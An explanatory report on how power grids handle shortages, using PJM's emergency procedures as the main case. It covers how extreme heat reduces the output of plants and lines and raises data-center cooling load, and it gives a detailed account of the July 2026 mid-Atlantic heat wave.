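# Data center power demand during grid emergencies and extreme heat

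## How a power grid runs short, and what happens then

An electric grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and local wires that carries electricity to customers. A grid emergency begins when the grid's operators expect too little supply, or too little capacity on the lines, to serve everyone. In the mid-Atlantic United States, demand is highest in summer, when air conditioners run hardest. Data centers, which house the servers behind websites, cloud software and AI, now add large amounts of demand to the same grids. In a heat wave, a data center may keep drawing full power, cut back, switch to its own generators or lose its connection. The outcome depends partly on its contract and the law, but the choice is necessary because of the grid's physical limits.

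### Power, energy and balance

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day and about 876,000 MWh, or 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) equates the electricity use of one such site with that of 100,000 households.

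A power grid runs short when supply is too low for the load, which is the power customers draw at a given moment. A region can have ample energy over the year and still be a few thousand MW short between 5 and 7 p.m. on one hot evening.

Grids store little electricity, so generators have to match demand second by second. Most large generators spin in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which in North America is 60 hertz (cycles per second). When demand exceeds the power going into the turbines, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops far enough, relays on local circuits disconnect customers automatically. At still lower frequencies, power plants disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. In its emergency operations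 manual, PJM (2026) instructs its dispatchers to use every emergency measure, including deliberate blackouts, before frequency reaches 57.5 hertz, the point at which generating stations disconnect. Deliberately cutting off some customers can prevent a much larger, uncontrolled blackout.

Operators try to stay well away from that point by holding reserves. PJM's ten-minute reserve must be at least as large as the biggest single loss the system could suffer, such as the failure of its largest generator. Some of it comes from generators already running in sync with the grid, and some from customers who can cut their load within ten minutes. PJM also schedules a thirty-minute reserve for the following day. It sets the size by multiplying the forecast peak by the sum of two rates, one for how far its forecasts have fallen below actual load and one for how often generators have broken down after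 the schedule closed. A grid runs short when those two errors combined exceed the reserve.

To look further ahead, planners use a cruder measure called the reserve margin. It is the available supply above the expected peak load, the highest load in a period, as a percentage of that peak. A grid with 125 GW of supply for a 100 GW peak has a margin of 25%. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards, put PJM's margin for summer 2026 at 26%, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). The margin shrinks to 3.8% if high demand coincides with breakdowns and reduced plant output. On a load of 160 GW, 3.8% is about 6 GW, or sixty data centers of 100 MW each. Such a case is plausible, since PJM's load passed 160 GW in summer 2025, above NERC's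 extreme projection of 159 GW for that summer.

### Too little power, or too little wire

A grid emergency can be a region-wide shortage or a local transmission problem. In a region-wide shortage, the region as a whole has too little power to meet demand, so an extra megawatt from any plant, or one less from any customer, helps. In a local transmission emergency, the region may have plenty of power, but the lines into one area are full, so only more generation or less load in that area helps. A data center near Chicago that halves its draw eases a region-wide shortage but does essentially nothing for an overloaded line into northern Virginia.

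If full transmission lines would trap the output of emergency generators inside one zone, PJM leaves that zone out of its call for maximum generation. The June 2026 revision of PJM's manual added a note that the procedures for transmission emergencies do not trigger the national alert levels, so one locality can be under emergency measures while no alert is in force for the region.

### The three alert levels

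NERC classifies power shortages by three levels of Energy Emergency Alert (EEA), and an operator may go straight to whichever level the situation calls for. PJM fits its own ten numbered steps around these levels. Its manual lists the steps in their most probable order, but dispatchers can reorder or skip them.

When available capacity nears the forecast requirement, PJM issues an advisory, typically three to five days ahead, and considers recalling power plants and lines from maintenance.

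**Level 1** means that the operator has committed every available resource to serving its firm customers and maintaining reserves, and doubts it can sustain those reserves. Firm customers are those whose service the utility may cut only as a last resort. PJM usually declares this level at least a day ahead, when it expects to need emergency generation or demand response. Plant owners and utilities put off maintenance and suspend risky tests. On the day, PJM may also recall power it had been exporting to its neighbors, but customers notice nothing.

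At **level 2**, the operator asks customers to use less power. Demand response is load reduction that a customer has agreed to, usually for payment, when the grid operator calls. PJM first calls on sites in its "pre-emergency" group, with 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice. That call does not raise the alert to level 2, but calling the "emergency" group does. The later steps in the manual are to order generators to run above their normal economic maximum and to buy emergency power from neighboring regions. Customers are called before this extra generation because the steps follow notice times, and some customers need two hours' warning.

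Level 2 also includes public appeals to save electricity. Utilities switch off non-essential lights and equipment in their own offices. If a big plant or line fails without warning, PJM can skip the sequence and order every generator to full output and every demand response site to its reduced level at once.

**Level 3** means that the operator cannot meet its minimum reserve requirement and that cutting off firm customers is imminent or under way. PJM declares it when it warns utilities to prepare to disconnect load, so the alert can come before anyone has lost power. One milder measure remains, a 5% voltage cut on local distribution lines, which makes much ordinary equipment draw slightly less power. In PJM's recent tests, this lowered load across the region by only 0.7%, or roughly 1,100 MW at a 160 GW peak.

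After that comes load shedding, the forced disconnection of firm customers to prevent a wider collapse. Utilities have five minutes to disconnect the amount of load PJM orders, and they keep it off until PJM cancels the order. Where feasible, they rotate the outage among groups of circuits, which is why these outages are called "rolling blackouts". Their plans must give priority to hospitals, police and fire stations, emergency call centers, wastewater plants, telecommunications, and the facilities that keep gas and power flowing to the grid. The manual's list does not mention data centers. If only some of PJM's zones are short of capacity, only those zones shed load, because PJM's rules forbid blacking out one zone solely to cover another's shortage.

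### Who decides

Five kinds of authority are involved in these events, but only PJM and the utilities act minute by minute. Under NERC's rules, PJM is both the Balancing Authority, which keeps supply and load matched, and the Reliability Coordinator, which declares alerts and has the final say over safe operation. Its manual gives the dispatcher "absolute authority" to order load shedding. PJM decides how many megawatts to cut and in which zones, and the utilities, which own the lines and switches, decide which circuits to disconnect.

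The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, so it rules on PJM's market terms, including payments for demand response. It has no part in the dispatcher's decision during an emergency, and PJM notifies it by email.

State utility commissions regulate retail service, including the terms on which a utility serves a data center. Those terms include whether the service is firm or interruptible (open to earlier cuts under stated conditions). A single data center can buy enough retail power to move the wholesale market, which makes state and federal authority harder to separate than when the largest customers were smaller.

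Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary declare an emergency and order whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity will best meet it. For example, the order cited above, issued in July 2026 at PJM's request, extended PJM's authority to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. PJM had nearly had to use that authority during an evening peak on July 2. Under the order, PJM still ran the grid and decided whether to call on the generators.

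### The data center as a load

Unlike most other customers, a data center draws nearly the same amount of power at every hour. Homes draw most when people are awake and the weather is bad, and offices follow the working day. The International Energy Agency argues in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that predictable load of this kind can lower average prices where a grid has spare supply, because plants and lines stand idle less. On the hottest evening of the year, the same steadiness is a burden, because the data center still draws about as much power as it did at three in the morning.

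Data center load is flat from hour to hour, but the load of AI servers can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, as thousands of chips start and stop work together. Operators are installing batteries on site to smooth these swings.

A data center's advertised size, such as "100 MW", may refer to its grid connection, the equipment the building can hold, or the power the site actually draws. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put the average use of grid connections at about 50%, but note that the figure is poorly documented. Owners ask for spare capacity for redundancy and maintenance. A site that draws 50 MW through a 100 MW connection can therefore pledge never to exceed 80 MW on a hot day without reducing its demand.

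Data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year, according to the IEA. Use at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. The 485 TWh was about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 TWh given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The agency projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total. In November it was still warning that their demand could double by then, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

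Data centers use a much larger share of electricity in the United States. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%. That increase would be a third of all growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030.

These numbers come from counts of servers and chips shipped, the power each draws, how hard it works, and the overhead for cooling. The method is sound, but the inputs are uncertain. Raising the assumed workload and idle power of servers that answer users' requests adds about 20% to the total, while cutting chip shipments by 15% lowers it by 11%. The central case also assumes that every custom AI chip shipped worldwide goes to the United States, which is surely too many, though nobody has the data to correct it. Pushing all the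 uncertainties one way or the other gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The IEA's 2025 projection for the United States, from a broadly similar method, was only about 430 TWh.

These annual totals do not convert neatly into megawatts. A total of 649 TWh over a year is an average draw of 74 GW, which implies 148 GW of connections if sites use half of their connected capacity on average. Grid operators need to know the draw at six in the evening on the worst day in July, and neither figure gives it. Official measurement is at an early stage. In March 2026, the US government's energy statistics agency announced voluntary pilot studies of data centers' energy use in Texas, Washington state, and the area of northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026).

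According to NERC's long-term assessment, quoted in the Department of Energy's order, PJM's demand is growing at its fastest pace in years, mainly because of data centers, while older generators retire and new projects run late. NERC rates the region at high risk of energy shortfalls over the next five years. PJM forecast that demand would peak at about 162,860 MW on the evening of July 2, 2026.

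### One site, three kinds of cut

Take a data center that draws 100 MW from the grid on such an evening. Suppose first that its owner has enrolled 20 MW in PJM's demand response program. The call comes with, say, an hour's notice, the site postpones some computing, and its draw falls to 80 MW. Over four hours that saves the grid 80 MWh. The owner chose to enroll, but the choice ends there: within the agreed hours, PJM's main program makes the reduction mandatory once the call comes. (A smaller program, which pays only for energy, leaves it voluntary.)

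Suppose instead that the owner has made no agreement, and PJM, under an order from the Energy Secretary, directs the site to run its backup generators in place of grid power. The site takes 100 MW less from the grid, and its computers do the same work as before. This is curtailment, a reduction in the power a customer takes from the grid, whether or not its computers slow down. The demand response in the first case was also curtailment, which the owner had agreed to by contract. If the owner had agreed in advance to switch to the generators for payment, the switch would also have counted as demand response.

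In the third case, PJM orders load shedding, and the utility opens the breaker that feeds the site. The draw falls from 100 MW to zero within minutes, and the owner has no choice. If batteries and generators keep the servers running, the effect on the grid is the same as in the second case. It is still load shedding, because a firm customer has lost its grid supply without agreeing to it.

The definitions are harder to apply if the same site has interruptible service. The utility may open the same breaker on the same evening and cut the same 100 MW, but in this case the utility is carrying out a contract. On NERC's scale, interrupting such a customer is a level 2 measure, to be used before cutting power to any firm customer.

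## What extreme heat does to power plants, lines and data centers

A heat wave raises demand for power and lowers supply at the same time. Most of the extra demand comes from air conditioning, which uses little energy over a year but uses nearly all of it on the same few days. *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system* (Young, 2026) reports that a fifth of homes in Britain, where few have air conditioning, would need active cooling if global warming reached 2°C. That would add only 2% to annual electricity demand, but it could strain the grid on the hottest days.

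A grid with 125 GW of supply and a 100 GW peak has a 25% reserve margin. Planners generally rate plants for ordinary summer weather, so that margin already allows for some loss of output. If exceptional heat cuts supply by a further 4% and raises demand by 5%, 120 GW of supply has to meet 105 GW of demand, and the margin falls to 14% before any equipment breaks down.

### Less power from the same plants

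A gas turbine's output depends on the mass of air it draws in each second, and air is about 3% less dense at 35°C than at 25°C. Hotter air also takes more work to compress, so output falls by more than 3%. Young estimates that most parts of the electricity system lose 5–15% of their maximum rating between those two temperatures. FERC's *Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2026), a staff report, cites a national laboratory's finding that extreme heat can cut the efficiency of some gas turbines by 25%. That figure is better read as a worst case for certain turbines than as an average. Even the smaller losses matter, because gas plants were due to supply about 43% of US electricity in the summer of 2026. Owners can recover some of the output by chilling the air before it enters the turbine.

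Nuclear, coal and many gas plants drive turbines with steam, then condense it, often with river water. Warmer water condenses steam less effectively, so the plant generates less power. A plant may also have to cut output because its permit limits how much it can heat the river, or because the river is too low to supply enough water. FERC's staff warned in May 2026 that low, warm water in the Missouri and Mississippi basins could force such cuts, and that drought on the Colorado River could affect up to 4,500 MW of hydropower.

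Solar panels lose 0.2–0.5% of their efficiency for each degree above 25°C, according to *Impacts on energy assets from extreme heat and heatwaves*, a 2025 study for the British government by McGuire, Naderi and colleagues. Ten extra degrees therefore reduce output by 2–5%, much less than the drop at sunset. Wind turbines tolerate heat well, but hot weather in Britain often brings little wind.

### Less room on the wires

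Current heats a power line, and the line sheds that heat into the surrounding air. As it warms, the metal expands and the line sags toward the ground, so engineers set a maximum temperature. British overhead lines have a limit of 75°C, and their designers assume summer air of 20°C. The heat from the current grows with its square, while the heat that the air carries off is roughly proportional to the gap between line and air. At 20°C that gap is 55 degrees and at 35°C it is 40, so the line can carry about 15% less current. (The estimate ignores wind and sunshine.)

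US operators are now building this effect into the limits they enforce. FERC Order No. 881 requires transmission providers to use ratings that vary with air temperature, and PJM already does. On most days these ratings free up capacity that a fixed rating would leave unused, but on the hottest afternoons they lower the limit just as the load on the line peaks.

The insulation in a transformer lasts half as long for every 6°C rise in its temperature, and the small transformers that serve neighborhoods generally lack fans or pumps to cool them. Soil protects buried cables from the heat for a few days, but not through a long hot spell. McGuire and colleagues compared temperatures with fault records from British local networks for 2018 to 2022 and found that faults became more frequent above 30°C. Young, citing the same study, says faults double above 35°C, but McGuire and colleagues caution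 that they had too little data to measure the effect accurately at higher temperatures.

### The hours after sunset

On a hot day, demand stays high into the evening, after solar output has fallen, because buildings hold their heat and people come home. Grid operators therefore watch net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, since other sources have to cover it. Suppose demand peaks at 150 GW at 5 p.m., when solar farms supply 14 GW, and is still 146 GW at 7:30 p.m., when they supply 2 GW. Ignoring wind, net load rises from 136 GW to 144 GW, so the grid is tighter at 7:30 p.m. than at 5 p.m. even though customers are using less power.

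WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, is particularly concerned about evenings in California for this reason. Batteries can help by charging in the afternoon and discharging after dark. *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid’s data center challenges* (Storrow, 2026) reported that three US grids broke their demand records in the summer of 2026. Texas got through its mid-July record with no price jump or emergency measures. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, needed emergency measures later that month, and prices soared in PJM.

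Storrow attributes the difference to Texas's large fleet of solar farms and batteries. Data from three grids over one summer cannot rule out other causes, such as luck with breakdowns, but the explanation is physically plausible. The difference also ran against forecasts. In May, FERC's staff had listed western Texas, but not PJM or the Southwest Power Pool, among three areas that might struggle in extreme conditions.

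### Why a data center draws more on a hot day

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to move outdoors. In dry cooling, fans blow outside air over coils of warm liquid. Warmer air absorbs less heat from the coils, so the fans have to run harder as the temperature rises. Past some point the site also has to run chillers, which are large refrigerators that use more power the hotter it is outside. Evaporative cooling needs much less fan and compressor power because water absorbs heat as it evaporates, but it works less well in humid air.

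Companies often describe new AI sites as "waterless" or "closed-loop". In a closed loop, the same liquid circulates past the chips repeatedly. The heat in that liquid still has to be moved outdoors, which takes more electricity in summer without evaporation (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026, *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*).

The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power used by the whole site divided by the power used by its computers. A site with a PUE of 1.2 uses 0.2 MW for cooling, electrical losses and lighting for every 1 MW of computing. Companies usually publish an average over a year or a quarter, which doesn't show how high PUE gets in the hours that matter to a grid. Ren and colleagues present simulations of a best-practice, liquid-cooled AI data center without evaporative cooling in Virginia and in Texas. Its PUE averages below 1.05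 over the year but often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours. PUE stays high for 5 to 12 hours a day over several months, too long for the site's batteries to cover on their own.

Other sites have higher PUEs. *Exploiting the Benefits of V2B Application on Peak Shaving* (2026), which studies how parked electric vehicles could cover a data center's cooling peaks, assumes a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4 for a site in Leesburg, Virginia. The site's cooling load is lowest at 4 a.m. and highest in the late afternoon. A technology company quoted by Ren and colleagues reports a peak PUE of 1.35 for a highly optimized dry cooling system in Central Europe, compared with 1.10 for evaporative cooling.

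A hypothetical site with 100 MW of computers would draw 115 MW on a mild day at a PUE of 1.15, which is between the best-practice simulation and the Leesburg assumption. On a hot day, at a PUE of 1.35, it would draw 135 MW, so the grid would have to supply another 20 MW for the same computing work. With evaporative cooling and a peak PUE of 1.10, the site would draw 110 MW on the hot day, or 25 MW less.

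Some companies claim larger savings. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes one as saying that evaporative cooling at its new Louisiana campuses cuts electricity demand by 25–35% during summer peaks. If that means the whole site's demand, the top of the range is hard to believe. A 35% cut would require the dry-cooled version to have a PUE above 1.5 even if the evaporative version used no power for cooling.

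Data centers need the most water on the hottest days, when towns are short of it too. Han and colleagues find that a data center's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. A large site can take over a million gallons on such a day, and some planned sites up to eight million. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for six million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority replied that "we just don't have the water". Developers who cannot get water turn to dry cooling, which strains the grid instead. Tanks can ease both problems by letting a site chill water at night and use it in the afternoon, as *Estimating data center water use* (2026) describes.

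Better cooling may not relieve the grid, because the power it saves can run more computers, as Ren and colleagues propose. A dry-cooled site with a 135 MW connection has room for 100 MW of computers at its peak PUE of 1.35. At a PUE of 1.10, it has room for about 123 MW, or 23% more, and still draws 135 MW on the hottest afternoon unless the utility reduces the size of the connection. Because PUE is a ratio, it doesn't show whether a site's total draw has fallen. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) notes that PUE also doesn't measure how abruptly a site's draw changes or how the site reacts to a disturbance on the grid.

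### A load that leaves no season for repairs

Data centers do make heat peaks worse, as critics often say, but mostly through load that is there all year. In the example above, the site adds 135 MW to the peak on a hot day, and 115 MW of that is there on a mild day in April as well. Heat accounts for only the other 20 MW, or 15% of the total, so the site makes the peak only slightly sharper. The full 135 MW is still a serious addition if no new supply comes with it. Air conditioning makes the peak much sharper because it adds a great deal of load in July and almost none in April.

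Load in April matters because owners take plants and lines out of service for repairs in spring and autumn, when demand is low. Adding 10 GW of air conditioning to a region still leaves demand low in those months, but adding 10 GW of data centers leaves 10 GW less room for repairs unless new plants arrive too. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) quotes Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, as telling FERC in October, "It really is like a rising sea level."

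PJM ran into this problem on May 18–20, 2026, when temperatures reached 97°F in Philadelphia and 96°F in Richmond. Load peaked at 136,222 MW at 5 p.m. on May 19, according to *Hot Weather Operations*, a presentation by a PJM dispatch manager (Dajewski, 2026). That was PJM's second-highest May peak in over a decade, but it was about 29 GW below the record at the time, 165 GW in 2006, according to *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026). PJM can serve far more when its plants are back from repair, but in May it had to declare a level 1 alert, recall plants and lines from maintenance, and call on demand response. This included about 710 MW in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones (Dominion is the main utility in Virginia) and 110 MW around Columbus, Ohio.

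Much of the trouble came from transmission limits, which restricted how much power PJM could send into the three eastern zones even though Chicago was no warmer than 79°F that week. PJM already had federal permission to order large sites onto their backup generators but did not use it. Dajewski told PJM's members that losing one large generator or critical line in those zones would have made the order necessary.

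It is harder to establish how much of this was due to data centers. The Dominion zone contains the northern Virginia cluster, whose flat load takes up line capacity every hour of the year. But Dajewski's presentation does not break down load by customer type, and unseasonal heat during repair season would have strained PJM anyway. The best evidence for a change is Pilong's account of a similar episode on October 12–14, when temperatures ran up to 20 degrees above normal and PJM again needed emergency procedures. "Two to three years ago, we would not have seen that," Pilong said. Pilong is an experienced operator, but PJM also has an interest in pointing to new load.

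A plant recalled from maintenance still needs the repair, and if the owner puts it off until autumn, the plant goes through the summer unrepaired.

### When the neighbors are hot too

The October heat also hit the grid operators to PJM's west and south. In an emergency, grid operators plan to buy power from their neighbors, which works when conditions there are normal. A large heat wave leaves every region short of power at once, and FERC's staff list this among the main risks of widespread heat.

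Europe had several such weeks in 2026. Britain's demand peaks in winter, but a heat wave set a June record of 37.7°C, and wholesale prices passed £500 per MWh on June 23. The next day the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, issued its first summer Electricity Margin Notice, a request for extra capacity for the evening peak. Wind was weak, solar output was fading, and the cables from the continent brought less power than usual because other countries were also short. Gas plants filled the gap and earned about £10 million from balancing the grid over four days, by Young's account. NESO maintains that the system stayed secure, but whistleblowers have made allegations about its decisions and record-keeping that week, and the regulator, Ofgem, is overseeing an independent investigation.

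NESO issued another notice for the evening of July 9, BusinessGreen reported in *Heatwave sparks grid operator's latest call for more power* (2026). It expected to be about 1.2 GW short at the peak, according to Yicai's *英国拉响电力警报* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

France, which normally exports power to Britain, gets about 70% of its own electricity from nuclear reactors. In July its operator, EDF, began powering some of them down to avoid releasing too much hot water into already warm rivers, according to CP24's *France heatwave 2026* (2026). By mid-July it had shut down three reactors and was considering cuts at seven more, according to Power Technology's *Extreme heat impacts French nuclear* (2026). In August the Meuse and Moselle rivers ran low, and lost capacity exceeded 5 GW, according to Industrial Info Resources' *France Cuts Over 5 GW of Nuclear Capacity*. Euronews' *Heatwave and jellyfish*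 (2026) reported that a fifth of French nuclear capacity was offline by August 12, partly because of jellyfish, which can clog the intakes of coastal plants.

Alexander's *Heatwaves intensify data centre crisis* (2026) presents the French outages as a growing problem for Britain. But Britain's two notices came in June and early July, before the worst of the French losses, which weakens the link. EDF said that heat and drought had very little effect on its nuclear production and that France was still exporting large amounts of power, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : le parc français bat son record de puissance indisponible* (2026). That can be true even though the capacity lost to heat and drought was the highest on record, because a few weeks of closures take little from a year's output. Annual output is the wrong measure for Britain's shortages, however, because they lasted only a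 few hours around sunset.

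## The July 2026 heat wave in the mid-Atlantic states

PJM's shortage at the start of July 2026 was also concentrated in a few hours around sunset. On Thursday, July 2, demand in its region reached the highest level PJM has ever estimated, and PJM took five emergency steps between 4:45 and 5:36 p.m. Nobody lost power because of the shortage, and PJM never ordered data centers to switch to their backup generators.

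### The week before

PJM had expected an ordinary summer peak of 156,400 MW, against 180,200 MW of available supply and 7,800 MW of contracted demand response, according to WDAD Radio (2026). Planners also prepare a hot-weather forecast, which they expect demand to exceed only one year in ten. The 2026 figure was 169,126 MW, according to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), an account by ReliabilityFirst, the regional body that oversees reliability in much of PJM's territory.

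On June 25, PJM issued a hot weather alert for June 30 to July 3 and recalled every generator that was out for maintenance (PJM, 2026). PJM would count any unit not back by just after midnight on June 29 as broken down. On June 29, it asked for federal permission to have large sites switch to their backup generators. The Department of Energy granted it the next day and also let power plants exceed their emission limits.

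As heat built from the west, PJM's daily peak demand rose from 144.2 GW on June 29 to 149.7 GW on June 30 and 161.6 GW on July 1, according to Dajewski (2026), in *June Hot Weather Operations*. PJM operated under a level 1 alert on July 1 and did not call any demand response. On July 2 the region's average temperature, weighted by where customers use power, reached an all-time record of 97°F, and Philadelphia reached 102°F. That morning PJM warned that demand could break its 2006 record, according to DiGangi (2026), in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*.

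### The afternoon and evening of July 2

PJM started with the customers who needed the most notice and worked down to those who needed the least.

| Time | What PJM did | Where | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | Called demand response with two hours' notice | Whole region | 9:30 p.m. |
| 12:30 p.m. | Called demand response with one hour's notice | Whole region | 9:30 p.m. |
| 3:45 p.m. | Called demand response with 30 minutes' notice | Eastern zones | 9:30 p.m. |
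| 4:45 p.m. | Called demand response with 30 minutes' notice | Western zones | 9:30 p.m. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Called the emergency group and declared level 2 | Whole region | 9:00 p.m. |
| 5:18 p.m. | Ordered maximum generation | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 8:40 p.m. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Warned that large sites might have to switch to backup generators | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 8:20 p.m. |
| 5:36 p.m. | Ordered "Deploy All Resources" | Baltimore, Pepco and Dominion | 8:30 p.m. |

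The calls before 5 p.m. were largely precautionary. At about 5 p.m., some generators tripped offline as demand neared its peak, according to a PJM statement quoted by Micek (2026). PJM then called the "emergency" group of demand response customers. These customers cut their draw from the grid by running on-site generators, which their permits allow only once PJM has declared level 2, according to *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026).

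Customers in the emergency group who had two hours' notice did not have to act until 7 p.m., more than an hour after load had peaked.

A "Deploy All Resources" order calls on all resources at once instead of following PJM's usual sequence. It covered three neighboring zones: Baltimore, Pepco (which serves Washington and its Maryland suburbs) and Dominion. PJM also asked the utilities to consider public appeals to save power. The backup-generator warning, issued four minutes earlier, meant that PJM could next order large sites to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM did not issue that order.

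Load peaked at 5:55 p.m., but PJM kept most of these measures in place for more than two hours afterward because net load was still rising. At peak load, net load was 148,990 MW, so wind and solar were supplying about 13,700 MW. Net load later rose about 4,500 MW to a peak of 153,498 MW.

PJM also had 18,363 MW of generation out of service at the peak, compared with 14,856 MW at the July 1 peak and 12,800 MW on a typical peak day in the previous three summers. Owners ran 94 generating units past their permit limits during the heat wave, and Dajewski estimated that this provided about 3,250 MW. PJM canceled about 4,000 MWh of firm exports and at least 13,500 MWh of non-firm exports. Dajewski told PJM's members on July 9 that PJM had used every available generator on July 2.

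The day-ahead price at PJM's main trading hub rose to $479 per MWh, a summer record but well below the $890 it reached during a January storm. Coal plants covered much of the extra demand. Their output rose 69% from the previous week, while gas plants' output rose 26%, according to EPRINC's *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026).

Some of PJM's customers thought the danger was overstated. PJM held about 6,500 MW of reserves above its requirement in the hottest hours, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026). The association's members pay for capacity, so they have an interest in the question, as does PJM. The figure may well be right, but it doesn't show that the emergency measures were unnecessary, because those reserves were what remained after PJM had called for about 6,100 MW of demand response, nearly as much as the whole surplus.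 Reserves in Ohio were also of limited use to Washington once the transmission lines between them were full.

### Two peaks and one record

PJM reported serving 162,713 MW of load at 5:55 p.m. on July 2. It estimated that customers would have used 168,158 MW between 5 and 6 p.m. if nobody had cut back under demand response, and it calls this estimate the unrestricted peak. The unrestricted peak is the better guide to how much supply the region needs because it includes power that PJM would have had to serve without demand response agreements, such as the power used by a factory that is paid to switch off.

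The two figures differ by 5,445 MW, which is less than the 6,113 MW of demand response that PJM reported. One likely reason is that the lower figure is a momentary reading while the higher one covers a full hour.

Whether July 2 set a record depends on which figure is used. The load served was 162,713 MW, below the record of 165,563 MW set on August 2, 2006, but the unrestricted peak was 168,158 MW, which is above it. Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*, used the load served and called it the second-highest ever. It would rank third on the list of past summer peaks published by PJM (2026), because the peak on a day in July 2011 was 163,853 MW.

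Four zones, mostly in Ohio and Kentucky, joined PJM between 2011 and 2018, so the 2006 figure is comparable only if it includes an estimate of their load on that day.

PJM said in July that it would take 60 days to confirm the new record, because it first had to measure how much load its demand response customers had cut. On October 15, David Souder, PJM's head of system operations, still called the record preliminary (Souder 2026, in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*).

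### How much demand response delivered

The 6,113 MW figure is the average reduction from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. that the companies managing demand response customers told PJM to expect. PJM's July statement called it preliminary "performance", although it was not measured. For July 3 the companies expected 5,037 MW. They had until September 14 to submit the meter readings that would show how much their customers actually reduced demand.

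Results from the previous summer give reason to doubt the estimate. In 2025, demand response customers delivered 67% of the reductions they had committed to, compared with more than 90% historically, and PJM's demand response manager could not explain the drop, according to S&P Global's *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (2025). PJM (2025) also found that customers achieved smaller reductions than had been reported in advance.

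If customers delivered only 67% of the 6,113 MW reduction expected on July 2, the true reduction would be about 4,100 MW, and the unrestricted peak would fall by 2,000 MW to about 166,100 MW. That would still exceed the 2006 record by nearly 600 MW. The July 2 peak would fall short of that record only if the estimated reduction was too high by more than 2,595 MW, or 42%. If customers instead delivered 67% of the 7,800 MW they had contracted to deliver, the reduction would be about 5,200 MW, and the peak would exceed the 2006 record by a wider margin.

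PJM directly measured the load it served, so a shortfall in demand response would mean that underlying demand was lower than estimated, not that the region came closer to a blackout than PJM thought. But on the next hot evening, dispatchers might again count on 6,000 MW and receive 4,000 MW. Dispatchers are relying on demand response more often. By mid-October, PJM had activated it on 15 days in 2025 and 2026, according to Souder, compared with eight days in the ten years before.

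### A regional shortage with a local one inside it

The alerts on July 2 responded to two problems that peaked at about the same time. Supply barely met demand across the whole region, so PJM called demand response everywhere and cut exports. The transmission lines into the Baltimore, Pepco and Dominion zones had also reached their limit.

The main bottleneck was the AP South interface, a group of high-voltage lines that carries power from the west toward Virginia, Maryland and Washington. PJM limits the flow on these lines because heavier flows lower the voltage at the receiving end, and if a line then failed, voltage in the whole area could collapse.

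PJM needed to ease a regional power shortage and relieve the crowded AP South lines, which required opposite changes to its trade with neighboring regions. It canceled exports to ease the shortage, but it also canceled roughly 12,200 MWh of scheduled imports over the heat wave because that power would have crossed the crowded lines.

PJM's names for its alerts followed the same division. It labeled the 5:18 p.m. order for maximum generation a "capacity emergency" but limited it to the eastern part of the region. It issued the backup-generator warning and "Deploy All Resources" under "transmission security". Over the week, PJM also issued 68 warnings that a particular line or transformer was so close to its limit that the utility might have to cut off nearby customers if other equipment failed.

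Local strain on the grid continued on Friday, July 3, after regional demand had eased. Many offices were closed for the Independence Day holiday, and demand peaked at 159.4 GW, almost 9 GW below the day before. Washington, at 102°F, and Richmond were both hotter than on July 2. PJM declared level 2 again at 2 p.m. At 5:03 p.m. it ordered maximum generation, this time only in the Baltimore, Pepco and Dominion zones, and at 5:22 p.m. it repeated the backup-generator warning for Dominion alone. PJM lifted both measures at 7:50 p.m., and thunderstorms cooled the region over the weekend.

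### The second heat wave

Heat returned on July 14. PJM's load reached 159,021 MW between 5 and 6 p.m. on July 15, almost as high as on July 3, but the highest alert was level 1. PJM did not call demand response or issue a backup-generator warning. It sent a steady 6 GW to the grid operator to its west, which it could not do during the first event.

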